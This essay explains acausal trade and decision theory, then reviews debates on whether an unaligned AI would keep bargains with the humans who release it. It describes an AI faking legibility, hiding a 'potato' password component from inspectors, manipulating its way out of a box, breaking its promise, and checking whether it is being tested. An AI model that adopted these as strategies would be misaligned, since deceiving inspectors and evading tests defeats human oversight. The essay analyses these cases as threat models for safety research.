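# Can agents trade with counterparts they cannot model in advance?

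## Trade without contact and what each side needs to know

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each agent acts on what it expects the other to do. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. It is easiest to understand by starting with an ordinary sale and removing its parts one at a time.

Someone who buys a used camera from a stranger in another city knows almost nothing about the seller's character and doesn't need to. If the camera never arrives, the buyer can demand a refund, leave a bad review or go to court, and the seller knows this before deciding whether to send it.

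The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, described an exchange without courts or reputation. Two people agree to a swap in which each leaves a bag at an appointed spot in a forest and collects the other's. They will never meet or deal again. Each has a motive to leave an empty bag, because the cheat gets something for nothing if the other bag is full and loses nothing if it is empty.

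Those two people still talked beforehand to settle the terms, but acausal trade doesn't require even that. Suppose Ada and Ben sit in sealed rooms with no communication between them. Ada cares only about gardens and Ben only about statues, wherever they are, even in a room they will never see. Ada's room has plenty of marble but poor soil, so in a day she can make one garden or three statues. Ben's has good soil but little stone, so he can make three gardens or one statue. If each works for themselves, they make one garden and one statue in total. If each makes what the other wants, they make three of each, and both are better off. They have traded acausally if each makes what the other wants because they expect the other to do the same.

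### The prisoner's dilemma

Ada and Ben are playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Ada's score is the number of gardens, and Ben's is the number of statues. Each can cooperate by making what the other wants, or defect by working for themselves. Each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
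|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | Ada 3, Ben 3 | Ada 0, Ben 4 |
| **Ada defects** | Ada 4, Ben 0 | Ada 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ada gets four gardens by defecting and three by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets one by defecting and none by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, so game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. The same is true for Ben, so they both defect and end up with one garden each.

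Trade generally has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, yet both prefer a swap to no swap. The same entry notes that the case for defecting requires only that each player know their own payoffs. Bill can therefore decide to keep his cap without knowing anything about Rose, but he needs to know something about her to decide to cooperate.

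Repeated dealing can make up for a lack of such knowledge. Hofstadter recounts a tournament in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod pitted 15 computer programs against each other, with each pair playing 200 rounds of the dilemma. The winner, TIT FOR TAT, was the shortest program submitted. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, so it needs only a record of that move and no theory of its partner. Ada never sees any of Ben's moves, so she has to rely on what she can work out in advance.

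### Newcomb's problem

The argument for defecting holds Ben's choice fixed while Ada decides. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle, which he credited to the physicist William Newcomb, that challenges this assumption. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

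Two-boxing dominates, since it yields an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. Expected winnings can point the other way. Let p be the chance that the prediction is right, the same for both choices:

- One-boxing yields, on average, p × 1,000,000.
- Two-boxing yields, on average, (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × p exceeds 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy, p, only needs to be above 0.5005, just over half.

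That figure is a condition on the gap between the chance of a full box after one-boxing and the chance after two-boxing, not on the predictor's track record. For a predictor with accuracy p for both choices, the gap is 2p − 1, and it has to exceed one in a thousand, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. A predictor can have a good record with no gap at all. Suppose it puts the million in the box for everyone, in a town where 99 visitors out of 100 happen to one-box. Its record is 99% accurate, but the gap is zero, and a visitor should still take both boxes because the million is there regardless.

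There is *dependence* between two agents when one's act would have been different had the other's decision been different. This can hold even if the first agent predicts the second poorly, but it does not hold if the first only guesses correctly by luck, however often that happens.

The philosopher David Lewis observed in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike is a Newcomb problem for each of them, with the other player in the role of the opaque box. Ada's version requires more accurate prediction than Newcomb's. If p is the chance that Ben's choice matches hers, she expects 3p gardens from cooperating and 3(1 − p) + 1 from defecting, so cooperating is better only if p exceeds two thirds. Newcomb's large prize is a thousand times the small one, while Ben can give Ada only three gardens for each one she forgoes. Each side has to anticipate the other more accurately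 when the return on cooperating is smaller.

### Four approaches to the choice

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. The box is already full or empty and she cannot influence Ben, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and plants her own garden. Critics object that such agents end up poorer. Defenders reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Some add that it could be rational to develop a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

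Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Taking a single box would be excellent news about its contents, so an EDT agent one-boxes. She also cooperates with Ben if her cooperation is strong enough evidence of his.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one calculator give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure of the other's answer, though neither affects the other. An imperfect model of the agent weakens the link between her choice and the prediction but doesn't destroy it.

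An *updateless* agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. If, before a coin toss, it would have agreed to pay a little on tails in return for a large reward on heads, it still pays after seeing tails. Some writers extend this to paying counterparts that the agent knows do not exist.

EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's boxes but can disagree when a correlation has a source other than prediction. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and separately gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although refined versions of the theory avoid this result. An FDT agent smokes because her decision makes no difference to whether she has the lesion. The parallel worry for a trader is that Ben's behaviour might correlate with hers only in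 the way that cancer correlates with smoking. EDT and FDT can disagree about whether that is enough to trade on.

### What a trader might need to know

Ada may need to know four separate things about Ben: that he exists and with what weight, what he wants, what he can do, and whether his act depends on hers. A small extension of the Newcomb sum shows how they combine. Let q be the probability that Ben exists, g the number of gardens he can make for each one she gives up, and d the amount by which her cooperating raises the chance that he cooperates, if he exists. Provided that statues are what he wants, cooperating beats defecting when

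q × g × d > 1.

With a predictor who certainly exists and a prize ratio of 1,000, this gives back the 50.05% threshold.

*Existence and weight.* Even if Ben is sure to reciprocate and can make three gardens, Ada should defect if she thinks the chance that he exists is less than one in three. If the parties live in different possible worlds or quantum branches, *measure* also matters. This is the weight one gives a world or branch when adding up outcomes across worlds. A counterpart that certainly exists can still count for very little if its world or branch has low measure.

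Each side needs to know what the other wants. Ada's statues get her nothing if Ben prefers fountains, and Ben has to know that she wants gardens. Ada also needs Ben to care about statues in rooms he will never enter, because an agent that cares only about its own surroundings has no use for what a distant partner can offer.

Each side needs to know what the other can do, since a counterpart with no soil can't repay anyone in gardens. Unequal resources are one source of gains, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points to another, diminishing returns. If the tenth garden in a room is worth less than the first, two rooms with identical soil can both gain by mixing gardens and statues.

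The decision theories give different values for dependence, d. A CDT agent sets d at zero for any counterpart she cannot affect, so she has no reason to trade. An EDT agent counts any difference in conditional probability, and an FDT agent counts only what comes from a shared or modelled decision procedure. The counterpart's own theory matters just as much. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) says that anyone would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist in these situations, since the favour won't be returned, while two evidential decision makers could cooperate if they thought it likely that they would reach the same decision. The same text imagines a "brand X" that compels each bearer to cooperate with every other bearer. Two X-bearers can trade, but an X-bearer need not cooperate with someone who carries an otherwise identical brand Y. Ada could therefore be unable to trade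 with Ben even if he is clever, well-informed and generous to his own kind.

Because the terms multiply, a large enough reward can make up for a small chance that the counterpart exists or for weak dependence, but no reward can make up for a term that is zero. Much of the disagreement about unfamiliar counterparts is over whether d is small or zero. Ben makes the same calculation from his side, and his estimate of d depends on what he knows about how Ada decides.

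All of this concerns what an agent knows before acting, not what it can check afterwards. The camera buyer knows little in advance but can check when the parcel arrives. An agent whose exact copy lives in another universe knows a great deal about how the copy will act but will never see it happen. Checking is also less useful when the result has no consequences. David Hume described two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. The second farmer would clearly see whether the first had received help, but neither expects the favour to be returned, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

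Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, distinguishes two cases of playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. A copy in the next room will interact with the player after both have chosen, but a copy in the next universe never will. Armstrong calls the second case "fully" acausal and notes that a simple method he devised for breaking acausal trade works there but not in the first case. In the fully acausal case, each side must rely entirely on what it knows in advance. *Inspection*, which means examining a counterpart's decision procedure (its source code, for example) before acting, is one way to get such knowledge. It can show whether the counterpart's choice depends on one's own, but it doesn't confirm that the counterpart delivered.

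### Where the idea came from

The main precursor of acausal trade is Hofstadter's *superrationality*. In a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he described a letter asking twenty friends to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone. Each friend's choice would count as a move against each of the other nineteen. Each pairing paid $3 apiece to two cooperators, $1 apiece to two defectors, or $5 to a defector and nothing to a cooperator if their choices differed. Each friend would therefore collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

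Hofstadter thought it was obvious that if reason alone determines what to do in the game, it determines the same choice for every player. Similarly, a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. The only possible outcomes are then that everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and anyone would prefer that everyone cooperates. He called a group of reasoners superrational when each relies on the others being rational, on their relying on everyone being rational, and so on.

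Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, which earned the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the cooperators hadn't followed his reasoning. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. The most instructive reply came from Scott Buresh. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and concluded that about a third of the players would cooperate, which was close to the actual six in twenty. He still defected, because he thought the others' choices didn't depend on his, so predicting them well gave him no reason to cooperate.

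Hofstadter also saw that the arrangement is fragile. In a related game where one nervous player can spoil the outcome for everyone else, a player who slightly doubts the others has reason to think they share the doubt, and it grows until everyone acts on it. He called this "reverberant doubt", and suspected that sharp logicians might give in to it more easily than "amiable slowpokes".

Superrationality relies on the players being alike and facing the same game. Stuart Armstrong relaxed both conditions in a series of posts from 2017. The introduction, *Acausal trade*, describes agents in separate rooms, each acting only in its own. They have different goals, may not know how many rooms there are, and can't be sure that the others exist or what they value. Each may give up some of what it wants to benefit others. To keep the model simple, Armstrong fixed the terms of trade at one for one. He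 also ruled out trade before existence, so an agent owes nothing to goals it might have had if things had gone differently. He warned that lifting this restriction could radically change acausal trade.

Hofstadter's friends and Armstrong's rooms leave open how much Ada must know about Ben in particular. Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that a trader must be able to tell how its particular counterpart decides. Others think the knowledge both sides already share, especially about humanity, is enough. Their usual example is an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, trading with humans in another possible world where alignment succeeded. Still others think a trader needs only a rough distribution over possible partners, even if it cannot single out any one of them.

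## The view that a trader must see how its counterpart decides

Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) that an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) rewards a counterpart only if the counterpart's act depends on the agent's own choice. In his view, humans dealing with an advanced AI don't meet this condition because they can't see how it will decide. FDT agents do one-box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with their own copies. Soares rejects the inference some people draw from this, that such agents are friendly to one another and so even an AI that wants only paperclips might leave humanity a few stars.

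### Dependence, not friendliness

Soares starts with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A being named Omicron puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another, then offers both to an FDT agent. The agent takes both, which surprises an onlooker who thought such agents always take only one. Omicron filled the $1 million box without regard to what the agent would do, so the agent would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

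The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. An *unconditional cooperator* cooperates whatever the other agent does. Soares's extreme case is the "cooperate-rock", a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. If Ada's partner were such a rock and somehow made three gardens, she would have three gardens by cooperating and four by defecting, so an FDT agent in her place would defect.

Soares allows an exception when other partners' cooperation depends on how an agent would treat a rock. Suppose 10% of possible partners are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. On Ada's payoffs, cooperating with everyone gets her three gardens from each partner. Exploiting the rocks gets her four from each rock and one from each other partner, or 1.3 on average. Cooperating with rocks would get her more on average as long as they made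 up less than two thirds of possible partners.

How an agent treats a rock therefore depends on who else it expects to face. Soares thinks the AI would weight these possible partners by wealth, because it cares how many paperclips each can provide. Humans who would hand over the universe on a guess are a very rich rock, and he doubts that the aliens who might object to exploiting such humans could together offer enough to make up for what the AI would lose by not doing so.

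### The paperclip-maker in the box

Suppose a human has confined the paperclip-maker to a computer and can choose whether to release it. The AI gets nothing while confined. Once free, it can grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and take everything within reach. The obvious bargain is for the human to free the AI in exchange for half the universe.

Soares doubts that any human would really be in this position. He expects the AI to hack or manipulate its way out, or a bureaucracy to release it because a competitor is close behind. For the sake of argument, he then assumes that the human controls the key and that the AI can't hack them.

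The human looks over the AI's code without fully understanding it. The AI seems to be the sort of agent that keeps bargains, so the human guesses a 50% chance of getting half the universe, which is a quarter on average. The next AI that somebody builds will probably give the human nothing, so the human turns the key.

Much later, the AI has spread through space and has to decide what to do with its resources. It considers whether the human would have kept it locked up if it had been going to break its word. The human would have released it anyway, because the human was guessing. Many treacherous AIs would have looked the same and been released on the same reasoning. Keeping the bargain would mean giving up half the universe for nothing, so the AI turns all of it into paperclips.

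The human wrongly treated the 50% as fixed, like the chance of rain. The AI chooses whether to pay, and its choice depends on how well the human can check. A human who releases AIs on a guess gives every AI of this kind a reason to cheat, so the real chance of payment is close to zero however promising the code looks.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about used cars in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who thinks that nine in ten cars work expects $9,000 in value and accepts. But if the salesmen can tell who understands cars, they will sell working ones to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else, so the buyer can't use the nine-in-ten rate to estimate the chance of getting a working car.

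A formula makes the condition exact. Soares doesn't give one, so this is a reconstruction. Let r1 be the chance that the human releases the AI if it would keep its word, r0 the chance that the human releases it if it would cheat, and s the share that a loyal AI hands over. Count the whole reachable universe as 1, and assume that the AI values paperclips in proportion to their number. A loyal AI expects r1(1 − s) and a traitor expects r0, so loyalty pays only when

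r1(1 − s) > r0.

Rearranged, this is (r1 − r0)/r1 > s. Loyalty is better for the AI only if cheating would reduce its chance of release by a larger fraction than the share it would save. In the story r1 equals r0, so loyalty doesn't benefit the AI, whatever the share. If the share is half the universe, the human has to release traitors less than half as often as loyal AIs. For example, if a loyal AI has a 90% chance of release, a traitor's chance must be below 45%.

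Both chances refer to the same AI. Soares accepts that humans who read the code of many different AIs would probably approve the aligned ones more often, but that doesn't give an unaligned AI any reason to keep its side of the deal. Its reason depends on whether the human would have refused to release that particular AI, despite its skill at appearing loyal, if it had been planning to cheat.

### Asking for much less

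Humanity could do a great deal with a single star system, which Soares estimates has roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe. If s is that small, r1 has to exceed r0 by only about one part in 10²⁴. Any human with even a remote chance of catching a cheat seems to meet that condition.

The AI has to be correspondingly more certain that the human's check made no difference before cheating is its better option. The last column below expresses that certainty as the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be about as unlikely as the check having mattered.

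| Share the human asks for | Loyalty pays if cheating cuts the chance of release by more than | Equivalent run of heads |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| One millionth | 1 in a million | 20 |
| One trillionth | 1 in a trillion | 40 |
| One star system | 1 in 10²⁴ | 80 |

Soares thinks a superintelligence could reach even the last row. He describes it as "75ish" coin tosses' worth of evidence. The number is closer to 80, since 10²⁴ is about 2⁸⁰, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. With a star system at stake, the AI could justify using resources on the scale of a star to study how humans think. It could scan brains and review what the human examined before turning the key. A human who understood the AI would have left traces of looking in the right place. It is far more likely that the human made a mistake, which the AI could find.

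The traces matter because they let the AI pay selectively. Suppose the human has a one in a thousand chance of inspecting the AI well enough to refuse a cheat. By the formula alone, the AI should be willing to pay almost a thousandth of the universe for its release. But if it can tell afterwards whether the inspection succeeded, it can plan to pay only in that case. The AI then gets out as often as if it always paid, at a thousandth of the expected cost. A human who saw the whole plan could refuse to release an AI that meant to cheat the versions of themselves whose inspection failed, but they would be turning down certain payment.

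A commenter on the post accepted the argument about large shares but not about tiny ones. The commenter thought Soares hadn't refuted the case that unaligned AIs are somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living humans want, and had instead argued about half the universe. The formula supports separating the two questions, because getting half the universe requires a human with real insight into the AI, while getting a star system requires only that the AI can't almost completely rule out such insight.

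The formula also assumes that each additional star is worth as much to the AI as the one before. An AI whose goal is, say, to protect its own reward signal might have little use for the final star. In that case s should stand for the AI's loss as measured by its own values, which could be far less than 10⁻²⁴. Soares grants that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. He also accepts that his numbers might be wrong and that humanity might end up with a few kilograms of matter for running minds on. His answer is still no, but for shares this small that answer is a guess about how certain a superintelligence can become.

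### False legibility and the hidden password

An AI that would gain from a deal has a reason to make its mind easy for the human to read. It has a stronger reason to make its mind only *seem* easy to read, because it would get the whole universe by faking successfully and only half by demonstrating its honesty. The human therefore has to understand the AI well enough to see that it has no way of faking. If the AI is a vast array of numbers whose workings nobody understands, a traitor could offer any argument for its honesty that the AI could.

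Soares describes one way to exploit the gap. The AI adds a small component to a part of its mind that the human finds obscure. The component makes the AI cooperate only with partners who can read its mind closely enough to extract a password, "potato". The human understands most of the design and decides that the rest is probably fine. An alien superintelligence reads all of it, finds the password and gets cooperation. The AI can then rob the human without losing the partners who can fully inspect it.

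Soares doubts that many aliens would refuse on principle to deal with an AI built this way, or that their trade would be worth more to the AI than half the universe. He is less sure about aliens that might refuse because the extra machinery makes the AI too hard for them to follow. Added complexity lets the AI exploit more gullible partners but scares off some of the cautious ones, and he doesn't claim to know how these effects balance. But if many species release AIs on a guess, there is a lot to gain by exploiting them.

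The human could ask the AI for help with checking, but *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that the human would then have to check the AI's tools. An AI that isn't very intelligent may be wrong about how it will think once it matures, and a very intelligent one can supply tools that mislead and safeguards it knows how to get around. The AI might be able to make a binding commitment, but the human couldn't distinguish it from a lie or an honest mistake, and that is enough to ruin the deal for both. Two programs that can read each other's code can avoid this problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans can't read an AI in the way this requires.

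Yudkowsky may once have required less of the weaker party. In the comments on Soares's post, a reader recalled an exchange from about 15 years earlier in which Yudkowsky argued that smart players should cooperate even in rounds that nobody will observe, because less able players would foresee a habit of defecting in such rounds even if they couldn't tell which rounds those were. The reader took this to imply that humans could build an unaligned AI and expect good treatment in return. Yudkowsky replied that by a less able player he had meant one that could still simulate the others faithfully, and that he hadn't realised they were talking about humans. The reader then quoted an old comment in which Yudkowsky seemed to have a human in mind. Either way, the weaker player has to predict correctly, but predicting what smart players do in general is much easier than inspecting a particular mind.

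### What remains to be settled after inspection

Even if the human can read the AI's mind, the human still has to know what share is on offer and refuse if it is too small, because otherwise the AI has no reason to offer more. Rival AIs are another problem, because if another laboratory is about to release one, the confined AI can look for a better deal there.

One commenter gave an example in which the first AI wants paperclips, the next one wants staples, and the human insists on half the universe. The first AI could refuse and stay locked up, on the understanding that its successor will make three quarters of the universe into paperclips and a quarter into staples. The human would then get nothing, and both AIs would do better than if the first had accepted the human's terms, which would have given it half the universe and its successor nothing.

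The same commenter thought that a smaller bargain would still be possible. An AI released six months earlier can reach some regions of space before its rival could, and the rival can't offer it that head start. The commenter thought the human might be able to ask for as much as "a solid galaxy or ten" in return. The commenter saw no further obstacle to a deal of that size if the box is secure, the AI can't hack the human, and the human can fully understand the AI.

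The human also has to specify the payment. Soares imagines someone who wants only diamonds and defines them as carbon atoms in a tetrahedral pattern. Even that leaves many details open for a mind that doesn't think in English, and what humans want is much harder to define than diamonds. Asking the AI to make the human wiser first and take instructions later doesn't help much, because "wiser" needs defining too. If the human instead gives labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, some of those labelled good will only look good, and the AI may conclude that the label means "looks good" rather than "is good".

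Another commenter objected that a superintelligence would know what people had meant, probably better than they did. A reply in the same thread distinguished what people intend to point at from what their data points at. That distinction matters for an AI whose goals come from the data, but less for one that is keeping a bargain. If the human's decision depends on whether the AI will deliver, the AI has a reason to use everything it knows about what the human meant. The human then has to confirm that the AI has the right thing in mind and is bound to provide it. This check is demanding, but it is part of the same task of inspecting the AI's mind.

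### Whether anyone able to check would need to trade

Soares's most ambitious claim is that inspection good enough for a trade would make the trade unnecessary. Someone who can confirm that an AI will keep a bargain, and that the bargain is good for humanity, could keep a superintelligence suspended on a disk until it produces the code for a second AI. The human would accept the second AI only after confirming that it would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humanity would want on reflection. If the first AI refuses, the human stores it and tries another. Soares argues that a human who can't recognise a mind that is unconditionally good to humans also can't recognise one that is good to them because of a bargain, since that property is more complicated.

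This scheme lets someone who can check a design but not produce one get it by trial and error. It answers the objection that finding a solution is harder than recognising one (anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm a factorisation that took a computer years), because the AI does the finding. But the AI will then search for anything that passes, including designs that exploit the checker's blind spots. It's also doubtful that the human could get the AI's help for so little. A commenter pointed out that all the AIs the human might try have a reason to adopt the same policy of refusing bad terms, so the human can't simply play them off against one another.

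The claim that the bargain is the more complicated property is also open to question. *Honorable AI*, an essay posted under the name Kaarel, proposes finding an AI of about human ability that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. Its makers would offer it half the universe if, for 1,000 years, it stops anyone else from building advanced AI while disturbing human life as little as possible, and then leaves. Suppose the AI never lies and can make itself into an agent that will do what it says. It can then truthfully refuse or accept, and if it prefers the deal to nothing, it will commit itself and then accept.

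Promise-keeping of this kind may be much more common among possible minds than human values are. Kaarel thinks that some living humans would keep such a promise to strange aliens, but that another evolved species would rarely develop specifically human goals. If so, checking for honesty could be easier than checking for goodwill, and half of Soares's argument fails.

The essay avoids the other half of the argument by considering a different kind of AI. Soares's paperclip-maker keeps its side of a deal only if doing so gets it more paperclips, so the humans' decision to release it has to depend on whether it would keep the deal. An honest AI keeps its side because it promised to. It might notice that the humans would have released any AI that said yes, whether or not it would keep its word. Kaarel agrees that many minds would then cheat, but counts them as not honourable enough for the plan.

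The humans still have to find the right AI, which is hard. Kaarel's condition is that fewer dishonest candidates than honest ones pass the test. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in a million is honest, and that a test passes every honest candidate and one in a thousand of the others. Among a billion candidates, 1,000 honest ones pass, along with about a million dishonest ones. For a candidate that passes to be more likely honest than not, the test must pass fewer than one in a million dishonest candidates. The search is much harder if the candidates know that somebody is looking for honesty, since they then have a reason to fake it.

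Kaarel also worries that most people who are honourable in ordinary life would not be honourable towards aliens. One test Kaarel suggests is to read what a candidate has written about Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if the driver can tell that the traveller will pay on reaching town. The driver reads minds better than humans could read the AI. Kaarel suggests that understanding a candidate civilisation might take a century of work, and admits to having no version of the plan that is easy enough to carry out before somebody else builds advanced AI, but thinks that somebody might find a practical one.

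In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise about how common honour is. They argue that human honour is a quirk of evolution, because a general distaste for cheating evolved more easily than a precise sense of when one's reputation was at stake. Even among humans, honour often fails when power shifts, as when European settlers broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. A promise from a young AI might also fail to bind the mature one, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Neither side has much evidence, since Kaarel extrapolates from a few unusually scrupulous members of one species, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a prediction about what training will produce.

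Checking one promise may therefore be easier than building a mind that shares human values. But it is still a substantial task, because the promise has to hold as the AI grows into something its makers no longer understand, and "disturbing human life as little as possible" leaves the AI a great deal to interpret. Soares is unsure whether humans could understand an alien mind well enough to trade with it without already knowing how to build an aligned one, but he thinks they probably couldn't.

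He also concedes that trade with an unaligned AI isn't strictly impossible. If the AI couldn't hack the human, and the human understood it completely and would release it only if it was going to pay, the AI would get more paperclips by paying. It would even have a reason to arrange its mind so that the human could understand it.

His requirement also applies to traders in different worlds. Distant benefactors who wanted to trade for humanity's survival would have to simulate the paperclip-maker and verify that it would honour the deal, and the paperclip-maker would have to verify that they would too. In Matolcsi's reply to Soares, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the benefactors are humanity's descendants in worlds where alignment succeeded, rather than present-day humans trying to read the AI's code. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that two superintelligences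 could understand each other well enough to make such deals.

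## The view that shared knowledge of humanity is enough

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, posted in September 2024, David Matolcsi proposes that humanity's descendants watch what unaligned AIs do and reward the ones that spare people, a job Soares thinks present-day humans can't do. The AI has to work out what the descendants would reward, which it can learn from humans.

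### Ten planets for one

Suppose humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads across a large part of the universe. Humanity then spends a small fraction of its resources recreating societies that are about to build advanced AI. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be good enough, since they only have to fool a young AI that can take over its world but hasn't yet built anything much cleverer than itself. If simulations aren't good enough, humanity's descendants could use real planets, let life evolve there under a sky of fake stars, and monitor everything with tiny robots.

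In some of these worlds an unaligned AI takes over. To earn a reward, it has to do the following:

- It prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise leaves the humans unharmed.
- It rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may step in only as far as it must to stop them from wiping themselves out.
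- It does this before it becomes much more intelligent, and before it starts testing whether its world is a simulation.

The descendants, helped by their own superintelligent AIs, check whether the rewrite will last. If it will, they reveal themselves and give the AI 10 planets in the real universe, to use as it likes provided it doesn't torture anyone. If the AI harms the humans or starts testing first, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

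An AI that has really taken over can't tell that it isn't in one of these tests. Let p be the probability it gives to being in one. If it spares the humans, it expects 10p planets from the test and gives up one real planet with probability 1 − p. Sparing them is better when

10p > 1 − p,

which means that p has to exceed one in eleven, or about 9%. (Matolcsi gives the payoffs but not the formula, which assumes that the AI values planets in proportion to their number.) He thinks that p would be well above that, because if successful civilisations run the scheme, more young AIs will find themselves inside a test than outside one. Soares denies that the number of simulations matters at all.

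The terms are even better for an AI that wants only to survive or protect its reward signal, because it has almost no use for one more planet and badly wants to avoid being switched off if it is in a test.

The deal depends on the deadline in the third condition. Soares's paperclip-maker could investigate at leisure whether the human's inspection had succeeded, and keep its side of the deal only if it had. An AI in Matolcsi's story would similarly like to become much smarter, find out whether it is in a test, and spare the humans only if it is. The descendants therefore reward only AIs that bind themselves to sparing the humans while still unsure. As a real AI spreads through space, it will grow more confident that nobody would bother to simulate so much, but by then it can no longer change its mind about Earth.

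The AI may find it hard to bind itself, because it has to make sure that its later versions and successors keep the commitment. This amounts to solving an alignment problem of its own. Matolcsi would let the AI take as long as it needs, and thinks a sensible AI would want to solve this problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

Despite the title, nobody cheats the AI, which ends up with more planets on average than it would get by killing everyone. The descendants lose, because to save one planet elsewhere they give up ten that they could have filled with happy lives. Matolcsi admits this is a bad deal for anyone who just wants as many happy lives as possible. He supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, though his descendants may not feel the same urgency once they are safe.

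### Who has to know what

The human in Soares's story has to judge the AI before turning the key, because after that the AI is out of reach. The descendants in Matolcsi's scenario also do the inspection Soares asks for, but they do it after the AI has acted, and they are much better at it than anyone alive today. They can watch the AI for as long as they like, stop it at any point, and examine its code with help from machines far more intelligent than it is. A hidden component like the "potato" password would be much harder to get past them.

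However, the AI they inspect isn't the one that took over the real Earth. If neither AI can tell whether it is in the test or in reality, neither can choose to spare people only in tests, so an AI that would spare them in the test for fear of losing the reward has the same reason to spare them in reality. This argument fails if the real AI can recognise reality, but Matolcsi finds it hard to see how a young AI could be confident that it wasn't in a simulation. The descendants could interfere with a simulated AI's senses and even its reasoning, and an AI can't know what computers exist outside its world or whether the same physics applies there.

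Present-day humans don't hand anything over in advance, so they don't need to understand the AI for the deal to go through. But the deal still depends on what the AI is like, because it might dismiss simulators it has never seen and take the planet in front of it. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with so little patience for abstract argument probably couldn't manage a complicated takeover, but he also points out that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take a simulation argument seriously. Nobody today can tell whether the first AI to take over will be like them. This uncertainty should make people less confident of surviving, but it doesn't cancel the offer. In Soares's story, by contrast, the AI exploits the human's uncertainty.

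The AI does need to understand humans. It can study their writings and, if it hasn't killed them, living humans. Matolcsi compares this task to predicting, in training, which actions people would approve of. Predicting what those people's descendants would approve of is harder because the AI has never met them, but he thinks it can make reasonable inferences.

Matolcsi wrote his own post mainly to give a future AI evidence that some humans really would go through with the plan. The AI should reason that if someone on this Earth made the offer while unsure how alignment would turn out, people in similar but luckier civilisations probably made it too. It shouldn't expect Matolcsi himself to be running the test. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) tells such an AI directly that exterminating humanity would not serve its interests.

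### Earlier versions

People have come up with this idea repeatedly, which supports Matolcsi's view that other civilisations would too. The earliest version he knows of is Rolf Nelson's 2007 post on the SL4 message board. Nelson wanted people to commit, before any rogue AI existed, to simulating such AIs later and shutting down those that turned on humanity. An AI that wanted to finish a long calculation would then have a reason to leave Earth alone, because if it was in a simulation, destroying humanity would get it shut down before it finished.

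This was a threat. Before looking at the outside world, an AI might protect itself by making itself unable to understand such threats. Others later recast the scheme as cooperation between rogue and friendly AIs. Matolcsi also avoids threats. He wants even an uncooperative AI to be glad it was created, partly for moral reasons and partly because a smart AI might refuse on principle to give in to threats.

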